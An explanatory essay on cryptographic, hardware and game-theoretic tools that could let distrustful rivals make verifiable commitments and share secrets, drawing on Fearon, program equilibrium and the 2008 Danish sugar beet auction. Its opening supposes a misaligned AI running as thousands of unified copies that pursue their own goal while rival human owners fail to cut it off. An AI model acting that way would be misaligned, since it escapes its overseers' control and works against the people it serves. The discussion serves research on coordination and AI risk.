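# AI tools for verifiable commitment and private information sharing among rivals

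## Why rivals with a common interest fail to cooperate

Rivals who face a common danger but don't trust each other need two things to act together. One is verifiable commitment, meaning a promise that the other side can check or that the promiser would lose too much by breaking. The other is a way to share private information so that a rival learns the one fact it needs and nothing else. Cryptographers, chip designers and AI developers have built tools for both. Companies already use some of them, and researchers now ask whether they could also help states and AI developers that distrust each other.

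Much of this interest comes from worries about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Suppose three states and four companies each run powerful AI systems that do what their owners want. Another AI is misaligned and runs as thousands of copies in several countries, all working towards the same goal. The seven owners have far more computers, money and factories than the misaligned AI, and each would be better off if all seven pooled what they know about it and cut it off. But the companies are reluctant to share records that contain trade secrets, one state suspects another of planning to keep its own systems running while everyone else pauses, and nobody wants to shut anything down first. The misaligned copies don't face these obstacles, at least if they are as unified as this example assumes.

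A group's coordination cost is what it loses in time, resources and missed deals because its members must reach and enforce agreements. The cohesion gap is the difference between how fully the parts of a unified AI act together and how fully rival human groups do.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

A large enough lead in resources might make up for the gap. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. Humans might then hope to end up, on average, with at least 99% of the universe's resources. This hope depends on the assumption that humans with aligned AI could "steal", or copy, any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, and do so to equal effect. The influence humans gain must also be flexible, because people do not yet know what they will want in the far future.

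Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* gives the argument behind the 99%. In a unit-sum game, every player picks an action and receives a share of a prize, and the shares always add up to one. Taylor also assumes symmetry, meaning that if two players swapped actions they would swap shares, so nobody has a built-in advantage. If a small coalition holds 1% of the players and a large one holds the other 99%, the large coalition can split into 99 groups, each the size of the small coalition. Each group draws its moves independently from the same (possibly random) plan that the small coalition uses. By symmetry, all 100 groups expect the same share, so the small coalition expects a hundredth of the prize and the large coalition expects the rest. In general, a coalition with a fraction (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can expect at least that fraction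 of the prize.

The 99 groups do not have to coordinate with each other. Players only need to coordinate within their own group, and only as closely as the small coalition's members do. Taylor counts this as a strength, since a large coalition would struggle to keep a joint plan secret from a small one. The cohesion gap therefore seems harmless at first.

I would be harmless if the prize were fixed and every group really did copy the AI's plan.

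Neither condition holds in the story of the seven owners. A war between two human groups destroys resources, whereas the total in a unit-sum game stays fixed. And a group that spends resources guarding against other human groups is no longer copying an AI that spends nothing on fighting itself.

The harm from rivalry depends on whether the waste happens once or continues. Suppose the human groups waste 30% of their resources fighting each other and the AI wastes none. Humans would still hold 98.6% of what is left if they started with 99% of all resources, but only 41% if they started with half. A lasting drag on growth is much worse. If the AI's resources doubled every year while rivalry held the humans' growth to 50% a year, the AI would catch up in about 16 years, even if it started with only 1% of the total. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a big lead protects humans much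 better against a single quarrel than against a permanent one.

Taylor cautions that copying a plan requires knowing something about it, and that the best way to gain resources depends on one's position, so a plan that suits an AI on rented servers may be no use to a government. The guarantee is also weak for smaller majorities. A commenter on her post pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half the prize. In the discussion under his own post, Christiano worries that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time, which would shrink the human share without a fight.

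A majority that acts together can also win more than its proportional share. In another of Taylor's games, every player picks a number, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize. If there are enough numbers to choose from, a majority that secretly agrees on a random one takes nearly the whole prize. This requires a joint choice that every member sticks to and no outsider learns, which is roughly what the seven owners lack.

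Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that "assumption" is an odd word for something researchers are trying to make true. Christiano replied that he meant it as a premise for arguments, and agreed that the research goal could use a better name. Tools for commitment and private sharing are part of that goal, and they matter to the extent that they bring the assumption closer to being true.

### Two obstacles to a bargain

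The standard account of why rivals miss deals that would benefit them all comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) points out that because war is costly, both sides would have done better to agree on the outcome beforehand, whatever it was, and skip the fighting. In his example, two players are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), and both would prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two states c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>.

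So a deal nearly always exists. Fearon identifies two main reasons why rational leaders may still fail to reach it: they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they cannot commit to keeping the deal. He allows for a third reason, that the prize cannot be divided, but thinks side payments usually solve this problem.

Lawsuits show the information problem on a small scale. Each side knows how strong its own evidence is, each may expect to win, and both pay lawyers for a trial that a settlement would have avoided. If both players in the $100 game are sure of victory, each holds out for $80 and no split can satisfy them. Talking does not help much, because a litigant with a weak case has reason to call it strong. Fearon proves a version of this for states. In his model, when states can say anything without penalty, a challenger makes the same demand whatever the other side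 announces, so the risk of war does not change.

His example involving states is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to far more than 100%, so at least one side was badly wrong. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not use that knowledge in negotiations. The Russians would not have believed an unsupported claim about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing the war plan to support the claim would have ruined the plan. To solve Japan's problem, a tool would have had to make the claim believable while keeping the plan secret.

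Fearon himself gives a reason to doubt that private information about military strength often causes wars. If it did, leaders in a crisis should sometimes infer that an opponent who refuses to back down is stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case of this. Some leaders may misjudge their chances in ways that better evidence would not correct.

The inability to commit is a separate problem that can prevent a deal even when both sides know everything. A buyer and a seller who live far apart may agree on a price for a used car and still not trade, because neither wants to go first. Escrow solves this by having a third party hold the money until the car arrives. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. They cannot learn to cooperate through repeated dealings, because a gunslinger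 who wrongly trusts the other is killed and cannot deal again.

In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they could not trust that he wouldn't use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to commit to making no further demands may have helped cause a war that both governments wanted to avoid.

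A shift in power creates the same difficulty. Let p<sub>1</sub> be a rising state's chance of winning a war now, p<sub>2</sub> its higher chance in the next period, c the cost of war to its declining rival, and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that both give to each period relative to the one before. In Fearon's model the rival attacks now if

δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c(1 − δ)².

Even if the rising state offered everything it has today, it might not prevent an attack, because nothing will stop it from using its new strength later. Its rival fears the peace it would then have to accept. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies this argument to states racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It argues that both obstacles, especially commitment problems, contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

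### The tools

A commitment device makes a promise impossible to break or not worth breaking. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists escrow, legal contracts and assurance contracts, in which pledges take effect only if enough other people pledge too. It proposes similar devices for AI agents, which could promise to avoid a risky activity as long as others avoid it too. *AI Verification* (Ben Harack, 2026) describes the fears that tools for sharing information have to overcome. States fear that rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead. It uses "prover" for the party that must show it followed a rule and "verifier" for the party that checks this.

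Techniques for computing on secret data address the fear of exposure. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their private data without learning anything beyond that result. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data while they stay encrypted, so an owner can use someone else's computer without revealing the data to whoever runs it. Two litigants could find out whether the most one would pay exceeds the least the other would accept, without either seeing the other's figure. Either could still enter a false number, however, so the motive to misrepresent remains.

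Cryptographic proofs do more to make a claim believable. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A cryptographic commitment is a short code, usually a hash, computed from a piece of data. It keeps the data hidden for now but lets a verifier check later that the data hasn't been changed. Despite the name, it doesn't bind its maker to any future conduct. Both tools help with the problem of private information, but only when the verifier has reason to think the underlying data is genuine. A proof about the Japanese army of 1904 would have needed trustworthy records of that army.

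Trusted hardware is a faster and more general approach. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to hide its data and program from the machine's owner. An outsider can learn which program it is running through remote attestation, a signed statement from the chip. The main use is to protect private information, but attestation can also support a commitment by showing that a machine runs the agreed rules. Every other check relies on the root of trust, the component or organisation that must be trustworthy, which here includes the chip's manufacturer. Harack thinks current versions are probably good enough for commercial AI, but would not count on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

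Smart contracts address commitment. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and it moves digital assets automatically when its conditions are met. A party that has locked up a deposit this way cannot simply back out. For events off the blockchain, the contract needs an oracle, which is a source of information about what happened. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement about the condition of a building, where a smart contract is no use without a reliable digital link to the building. A smart contract could not have held back Stalin's army either, though a large enough deposit might have made sending it more expensive.

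An AI intermediary is an AI system that receives confidential information from several parties and returns only an agreed output. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an auditor that two organisations hire together. It reads all of one side's data and reports to both on the questions they agreed, and the data are then deleted from its servers. Such a system could handle questions too vague for a formal proof, so it might help with the information problem. Cheap AI arbitration could help with commitment by settling disputes over whether someone broke a deal. But both sides have to trust the AI, and Forethought concedes that high-stakes negotiation needs better security than exists today. It also notes that, according to impossibility theorems, no mediator can ensure that honesty is always in each party's interest unless the parties give up many good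 deals. The same confidentiality could also help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup.

Ideal versions of these tools would let each side inspect the other's decision-making before choosing its own, a situation game theorists study as program equilibrium. Real versions have to be judged case by case, according to which of the two obstacles each tool removes, for whom, and at what stakes. The stakes matter because the people who might try to steal a farmer's auction bid have very different means from those who might try to steal the design of a nuclear warhead.

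## What perfect commitment and disclosure tools could achieve in theory

With perfect tools, anyone could make unbreakable promises and prove any fact about themselves. Game theorists have found that rivals could then, in principle, reach almost any deal that benefits them all. But they would still have to agree on which deal to choose and avoid committing too early, and any facts that nobody could prove would still cause problems.

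### A dispute over a prize worth 100

States A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A is either weak, with a 0.4 chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 0.7 chance. Only A knows which, and B thinks the two equally likely. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or goes to war.

A weak A expects 30 from war (40 less the 10 it loses by fighting), and a strong A expects 60. Both types would accept an offer of 60, which would leave B with 40. Only a weak A would accept 30. If B offers 30, it keeps 70 half the time and fights a strong A the other half, which is worth 20 to B (a 0.3 chance of 100, less 10). B's average is then 45, which is more than 40, so it offers 30. War happens half the time, and because each war destroys 20, the two states together lose 10 on average.

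B accepts a risk of war with its eyes open, because the safe offer would overpay a weak opponent. The gamble stops being worthwhile once B puts the chance that A is strong above 0.6. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give the general threshold for disputes of this kind:

(p<sub>S</sub> − p<sub>W</sub>) / (p<sub>S</sub> − p<sub>W</sub> + c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>)

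Here p<sub>S</sub> and p<sub>W</sub> are the chances of winning for a strong and a weak A, and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. B gambles over a wider range of beliefs when the strong and weak types differ more and when war costs less.

Now suppose A can prove its strength, for example by admitting inspectors whom B trusts. A strong A does so, and B offers 60. A weak A has nothing useful to show, so B takes its silence as a sign of weakness and offers 30. Economists call this process unraveling. It prevents the wars, and B gets the whole benefit. B's average rises from 45 to 55, while A still gets 30 or 60, the same as it would have expected from fighting. Since a strong A gains nothing by proving its strength, it would stay silent if disclosure had any downside, however small.

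Disclosure could greatly weaken the side that discloses. Suppose A's strength comes from a secret weapon, and inspectors who see it learn how to counter it. A's chance of winning then falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so A would expect only 40 from a war, and B would offer only 40. A does better to stay silent and fight, because it can then expect 60. B can no longer infer weakness from silence, so it goes back to offering 30, and half the disputes again end in war.

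B could promise A 70 in return for proof that A is strong. Both would gain, since a strong A would get 70 instead of 60, and B would get 30 instead of the 20 it expects from fighting a strong A. But once B has seen the weapon, it does better by breaking its promise and offering 40. A will therefore disclose only if B has already bound itself to give 70, an arrangement called conditional disclosure.

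| Situation | Weak A gets | Strong A gets | B's average | Average loss to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No way to prove strength | 30 | 60 | 45 | 10 |
| Harmless proof | 30 | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| Proof exposes the weapon, B not bound | 30 | 60 | 45 | 10 |
| Proof exposes the weapon, B bound to pay 70 for it | 30 | 70 | 50 | 0 |

B has to stay bound after the inspection too. Once it knows about the weapon, it would expect 40 from a war but gets only 30 from the settlement, so it has a reason to attack for as long as that knowledge stays useful.

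In the version that DiGiovanni and Clifton analyse, the secret is the location of a weak point, which inspectors would discover while assessing the army. They note that conditional disclosure is unnecessary if a state can prove its strength while keeping the weak point hidden. So a zero-knowledge proof, if it worked for armies, could replace a commitment device here. But some secrets are hard to separate from the facts a party wants to prove. They give the example of a neural network without cleanly divided modules, whose owner may have to reveal all of it to prove anything about part of it.

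### Programs that read each other's code

A will disclose if B is bound to pay, but B will bind itself only if A is bound to disclose and keep the peace, so each commitment depends on the other.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how two such promises can take effect together. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In the paper's example, two programmers decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Each submits a program to make the decision, and each program can read the other's text. Both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

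The texts match, so both programs cooperate. A programmer who submits anything else faces a defector and does no better than if both had defected. Neither programmer can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The programs cooperate even though they meet only once, so the method could in principle help Fearon's gunslingers. In *Program equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) trace the idea, which Tennenholtz formalized, to a 1988 article by Howard.

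The method extends to games with any number of players. Each player submits a program containing an agreed plan and a punishment for each player whose program differs. Tennenholtz proved that this can support any outcome the players could produce by acting independently, as long as each gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

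*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) considers any device that commits a player, including a lawyer. In its divorce example, each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, they settle, and neither can gain by switching lawyers. The paper also shows that conditional promises can be incompatible. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

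Their solution is to make each device respond to the other device rather than to the action that device selects. A shop's advertisement would have to name a definite price for every advertisement its rival might print. Similarly, A's promise to disclose would depend on which contract B has signed, so A would not have to wait to see how B behaves.

Some fair deals need a lottery, for example when two parents both want custody of a child. Kalai and colleagues have each parent put the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. One parent gets custody if the numbers match and the other if they differ. Either can make the odds even by choosing at random, so neither can rig the result. Cryptography can replace the envelopes. Each parent publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and nobody else can tell which until that parent reveals the factors. In one of Kalai and colleagues'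 games, commitment devices that use lotteries can give both players a payoff of 5, while Tennenholtz's programs can give them at most 3⅛ each.

Players may not need to read each other's devices. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) shows that if they take turns committing to small payments to one another, they can reach any outcome that has the highest total payoff and that everyone prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. But the proof requires all players to know each other's payoffs, which A and B don't.

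### Commitment and disclosure together

Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) added private information to these games but gave players no way to prove what they know. So they can reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying. In the dispute between A and B, this rules out any peaceful settlement that gives a strong A more than a weak A, because a weak A would claim to be strong.

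*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) removed that restriction by letting players prove their secrets to one another. All players submit their devices simultaneously. Each device determines what its owner will do and who will learn the owner's secret, depending on which devices the others have submitted. The model assumes that players can withhold their secrets but not lie about them, that they start with the same beliefs about how likely each secret is, and that all devices can read a random signal that nobody controls.

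Under these assumptions, an outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce it through their joint actions, and each player, knowing its own secret, must expect to do at least as well as it would if the others punished it. The possible equilibria include every efficient outcome that meets the second condition. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse.

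Simple devices achieve this. If every player has submitted the agreed device, the devices disclose the players' secrets and carry out the deal. If one player has submitted something else, the other players' devices share their secrets with each other but not with that player, and punish it. For example, A's device would admit B's inspectors only if B's device pays 70 for proof that A is strong. Neither state has to go first, and no mediator has to hold the secret.

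Devices that require an exact match would be hard to use, though. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". One extra blank space in an otherwise identical program would trigger the punishment, and rivals who write their own software are unlikely to produce identical text. A sturdier program would run the other program to see what it does. But the other program may do the same, and then each would simulate the other simulating it, without end.

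Oesterheld had already solved the problem of endless simulation for two players without private information. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. Each layer of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so if ε is 1%, the chain ends after 100 layers on average. The innermost program cooperates, the one above it copies that choice, and so on up to the real decision.

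Secrets and additional players complicate this, because each program has to run several others and the number of simulations multiplies with every layer. If each program stopped at random independently of the others, the process might never finish. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having all programs at the same layer receive the same random number, so that they stop together. The process is certain to end once two layers in a row draw a number below ε, which must eventually happen. The programs have no access to how many layers deep they are, because a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate there and cheat in the real game.

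A player can still gain a little by cheating, because the other program sometimes cooperates without running a simulation first. The expected gain is at most u((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1), where u is the largest payoff any player can get. If u is 100 and ε is 1%, the limit is about 2. A smaller ε reduces the gain but makes the simulations longer. Cooper and colleagues prove that without the shared random signal, programs that work by simulation cannot achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

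All this is an upper limit on what rivals could achieve, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems are transparent enough to reach it. A player has to convince others that it will run the code it shared. The code might also reveal the secret before anyone has met the conditions for disclosing it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that players may be unwilling to reveal their strategies and that separately designed devices may not work together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reported that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications.

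### Values that nobody can verify

Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't measure how badly a government wants an island or how many casualties it would accept. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that private values like these can prevent mutually beneficial deals, however the negotiation is designed.

Suppose a seller has one object and there is a single buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two ranges of possible values overlap, and every value within each range is possible. Then no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, unless an outsider adds money or some traders take part at an expected loss.

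The proof covers every possible procedure by using the revelation principle. Suppose traders overstate or understate their values under some procedure. A broker could instead ask for their true values, work out how each would have bluffed, and apply the original procedure to those bluffs. The traders would have no reason to lie to the broker, who already bluffs for them as well as they could themselves. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore need to study only procedures that give traders no reason to lie, and they show that none of these completes every worthwhile trade.

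In their main example, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best possible procedure makes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. In one such procedure, both name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 30 asks for 45, and a buyer who values it at 50 offers about 42, so they don't trade, although a trade would have created 20 in value. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail like this, but they are the least valuable ones, so the traders lose only about 16% of the possible gains. For every worthwhile trade to happen, an outsider would have to pay the traders about 17 per negotiation, which is as much as they would gain from trading on average.

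Secure multiparty computation would keep the bids secret without changing any of this, because the theorem holds whatever the rules of the negotiation. However, Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that the theorem can fail when values take only a few levels. If the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The dispute between A and B also has only two levels, and a flat payment of 60 would keep the peace without any proof of strength. B prefers to gamble, but would accept if the alternative were certain war, which would give it 35 on average. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that fully efficient trade is also sometimes possible when traders' wealth affects how much they want the object.

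A government's willingness to fight probably varies by degrees, so the theorem likely applies to it. But the loss in the main example is modest, and the theorem does not imply that most bargains over unverifiable values must fail.

### Choosing a deal and committing too early

Even with perfect proof, A and B would still have to choose a settlement. A strong A must get at least 60 and a weak A at least 30, while B must average at least the 35 it would get if A always fought. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices can support any peaceful settlement within these limits, so B's average could be anywhere from 35 to 55. B gets 45 without any tools, so some of these settlements would leave it worse off.

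Kalai and colleagues compare the choice to picking from a stack of contracts at an estate agent's office, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think talking beforehand usually solves this problem. That may work for a house sale, but rival states often disagree about what is fair, and each has a reason to hold out for the agreement it likes best.

A player can also try to force the other to concede by committing first. Suppose A binds itself, whether strong or weak, to fight unless it gets 60. B does best to agree, because keeping 40 is better than an average of 35 from certain war. A weak A thus doubles its share by threatening a war it would not have wanted to fight. B can protect itself by first binding itself never to offer more than 30. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they fight every time, even when A is weak. The average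 loss rises to 20, twice what it was without the tools.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how agents can come to want to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. He focuses on consequentialists, by which he means agents who consider only the consequences of their options, even if someone created those options out of malice. Such an agent gives in to an extortionist whenever refusing would be worse, so others have a reason to threaten it before it can threaten them. An agent known for never giving in would attract fewer threats, but refusing is also a commitment, and two agents that both refuse to give way can still end up at war.

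Nobody has a reliable solution to commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that superintelligent AI could escape them, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, narrower claim is that if two commitments overlap slightly, the proposed method would stop the overlap from escalating into disaster.

Hammond and colleagues warn more generally that a device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. Ransomware becomes more effective if the hacker can guarantee that the victim's files will be restored after payment. Their most alarming example is the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. Once it was triggered, there would have been little chance to stop it. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting where AI systems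 may make commitments and researching commitments that the parties can renegotiate when circumstances change. But A can't safely show its weapon if B can reopen the deal afterwards. A good device would let both states withdraw while they compare terms, but bind them once the inspectors have been inside.

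## The Danish sugar beet auction: computing on secret bids

Danish sugar beet farmers had a simpler problem than the two states with the secret weapon. Courts already enforced their promises, so commitment was no obstacle. In January 2008 they needed a market to trade with each other, but whoever ran it would normally have seen figures that the farmers wanted to hide from their only customer. They used secure multiparty computation instead. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues wrote that they believed this was the technique's first large-scale practical application.

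### Why neither side could run the market

Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beets, and all sold to one company, Danisco. Each farmer held a contract that gave the right and the duty to deliver a certain amount. Then the European Union cut its support for sugar, and one of the three Danish factories closed. Many growers near the closed factory wanted to sell their contracts, and more efficient farmers elsewhere could have used them. Bogetoft, Boye and colleagues (2007), in *Reallocating sugar beet contracts*, estimated that if the most efficient farmers held the contracts, production would fall by only 25% under the reform, although profits would drop substantially.

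Until then, farmers had traded contracts in pairs, through newspaper advertisements and personal contacts. The project's economists proposed a double auction. Each farmer states how much they would buy or sell at each possible price, and the auctioneer finds the market clearing price, at which total supply equals total demand. Everyone then trades at that price. Pagter adds in *Using Market Design and Cryptography to Enable New Business* that in a market this large, a farmer does best to bid truthfully. One bid among a thousand hardly moves the price, so a farmer gains very little from the kind of bluffing that ruins trades in Myerson and Satterthwaite's case of a single buyer and a single seller.

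However, a truthful bid shows how much a farmer can earn from beets. Danisco was renegotiating the contracts, including what it paid, and could have used the bids to judge how hard to bargain. Even if it never did, farmers might have bid differently out of fear that it would, distorting the auction price. The growers' association, DKS, could not run the auction alone either, because Danisco administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts.

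A consultancy would have been expensive. The two sides would also have had to agree on who could see the data and when, and who would be responsible for a leak. Bogetoft and colleagues think negotiating such questions could have halted the project.

### Adding and comparing hidden numbers

Secret sharing splits a number into pieces called shares. A single share reveals nothing about the number, but anyone with enough shares can work it out. The auction used Shamir secret sharing, which hides each number as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis.

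Suppose a farmer wants to hide the number 7. The farmer's computer picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3. It sends one result to each of three servers. Another farmer hides 5 in the same way, using 5 + 2x.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 3x | 10 | 13 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 + 2x | 7 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Sum | 17 | 22 | 27 | 12 |

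Each server adds its own two shares without contacting the others. The sums lie on a new line, 12 + 5x, whose value at x = 0 is the total. Any two servers can calculate it from their sums. Servers 1 and 2 hold 17 and 22, so the line rises by 5 at each step and equals 12 at x = 0. As long as the servers pool only their sums, they learn the total but neither farmer's number.

A server that holds only the 10 cannot work out where the line starts without the slope. With ordinary numbers, the 10 would still leak some information, because anyone who knew the slope was positive could infer that the secret was below 10. The real system therefore kept only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, which makes every starting point equally likely.

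Multiplication takes more work than addition. If each server multiplies its two shares, the results are 70, 117 and 176, which lie on a curve instead of a line, so recovering the product takes all three servers (3 × 70 − 3 × 117 + 176 = 35). To continue calculating in secret, each server splits its result into new shares and sends them to the others. The servers combine what they receive into shares of the product that lie on a line again. Every multiplication therefore needs a round of messages, unlike addition.

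Comparing two hidden numbers takes many such rounds. The auction needs to know only which number is larger, so the servers should not subtract their shares and reveal the difference, which would also show how far apart the numbers are. For numbers below 8, they can instead add 8 to the difference and write the result as four binary digits. Comparing 7 with 5 gives 2 + 8 = 10, or 1010 in binary, while comparing 5 with 7 gives -2 + 8 = 6, or 0110. The leftmost digit is 1 if the first number is at least as large as the second and 0 otherwise, so the servers need to reveal only that digit.

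To do so, they subtract a large random number that none of them knows, although they hold shares of each of its binary digits. They can safely reveal the result because the random number masks the difference. They then add the random number back in hidden form, one digit at a time, multiplying hidden digits to work out the carries. Bogetoft and colleagues reduced this to fewer than 20 rounds of messages for 32-digit binary numbers, and fewer than 10 with a further shortcut, compared with more than 100 for an earlier method.

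### From bids to a price

Danisco, DKS and SIMAP (the research project that built the system) each controlled one server. Before the auction, a representative of each stored its server's secret key on a password-protected USB stick.

Farmers logged in to a website and downloaded a small program. A sample bid in ERCIM News, a European computing magazine, offers to buy 100 tons if the price is 700 kroner or less, and 300 tons if it is 400 or less. The program turned each bid into a list of 4,000 quantities, one for every possible price. It split each quantity into shares and encrypted the shares so that each server could decrypt only its own. A database stored the encrypted shares until bidding closed.

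On 14 January 2008, the three representatives plugged in their USB sticks and typed their passwords. Three ordinary laptops on a local network then carried out the computation:

1. Each laptop decrypted its own shares.
2. For each price, it added up its shares of all the buying bids and all the selling bids. The laptops now held total demand and total supply in hidden form.
3. Together they compared demand with supply at the middle price. If demand was larger, the clearing price had to be higher, so they discarded the lower half of the prices and tried the middle of the upper half. About 12 comparisons are enough to search 4,000 prices this way.
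4. They revealed the clearing price and the quantity each farmer would buy or sell at it.

The laptops also revealed the result of each comparison. This did no harm, because anyone who knows the clearing price can already tell that demand exceeded supply below it. Supply and demand may not match exactly at any price, so the laptops found the prices just above and below the crossing point and, where necessary, opened a few bids at the margin. Rules the parties had agreed on beforehand determined the final price.

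If the price had been 500 kroner, Danisco would have learned that the farmer in the sample bid was buying 100 tons, but not that the farmer would have paid 700.

The auction had 1,229 participating farmers, each of whom could bid to buy, sell or both. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports about 2,400 bids. Production rights for about 25,000 tons changed hands. Bogetoft and colleagues did not time the real auction because they thought it wrong to compute anything they had not told the participants about, but ERCIM News reports that it took about thirty minutes. Talviste's *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (2015) reports that decrypting shares took most of that time. Comparisons are slow, but their number depended on the number of prices, not the number of farmers. In an ordinary auction,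 where the highest bid wins, the number of comparisons would grow with the number of bidders.

In an online survey after they had bid, 35% of the farmers who responded strongly agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important, and another 43% agreed. Only 3% disagreed, and the rest didn't know. These answers don't show how many farmers would have stayed away from an ordinary auction. Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledge that Danisco and DKS had a major reason to take part whether or not the system was secure, because they needed an exchange and this one was cheap.

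### How many servers could collude

The security proof allows for one dishonest server out of three and any number of dishonest farmers, as long as they all follow the protocol and only look at the data they receive. Cryptographers call such participants semi-honest or passive. This type of protocol stays secure if fewer than half of the servers collude. In the auction, any two servers could have pooled their shares and read every bid, just as the servers that hold 10 and 13 can work out the 7.

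A farmer who worried about Danisco therefore had to trust both DKS and SIMAP, since either could have given Danisco the shares it lacked. The auction's protocol did not match Copenhagen Business School's announcement that each party might need to trust only itself, though some other protocols do achieve this.

The protocol also didn't protect against a server that broke the rules. Suppose Server 1 reports 18 instead of 17 in the earlier example. Combined with Server 2's 22, this gives a total of 14 instead of 12. The other servers could detect the error because 18, 22 and 27 don't lie on a line. But this check fails after a multiplication, because the shares then lie on a curve, and a curve of the same type can be drawn through any three points. A cheating operator could in principle have distorted the price unnoticed.

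The three organisations accepted this risk because none of them seriously suspected the others of sabotage. They mainly wanted to avoid holding the bids. Bogetoft and colleagues write that semi-honest security lets an organisation "choose not to know", so it is not solely responsible for keeping the data secret. The system also lacked protection against malformed bids, since a farmer would have had to rewrite the bidding program to send one and had little reason to. Such protection would not have caught a false bid that was well-formed.

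The project team considered a more efficient design in which one party shuffles the encrypted bids and another decrypts them without knowing whose they are. But the decrypting party would have seen how much farmers wanted to trade at every price, and a monopolist could use that information even without names.

Collusion thresholds also give little protection unless different people control the servers. An Estonian association of technology companies used secure multiparty computation in 2011 to compare its members' profits and labour costs. Three companies hosted the servers, but Talviste reports that one person administered all the servers and could have reassembled the data.

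### Use since 2008

The Danish auction became annual, and Pomcor's *Trip Report* on a 2011 meeting of cryptographers describes every round up to then as successful. The Estonian association ran its comparison twice, then decided it didn't need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method. By 2023 the bank J.P. Morgan was using a system designed to match clients' orders without exposing them, which Polychroniadou, Asharov and colleagues present in *Prime Match*.

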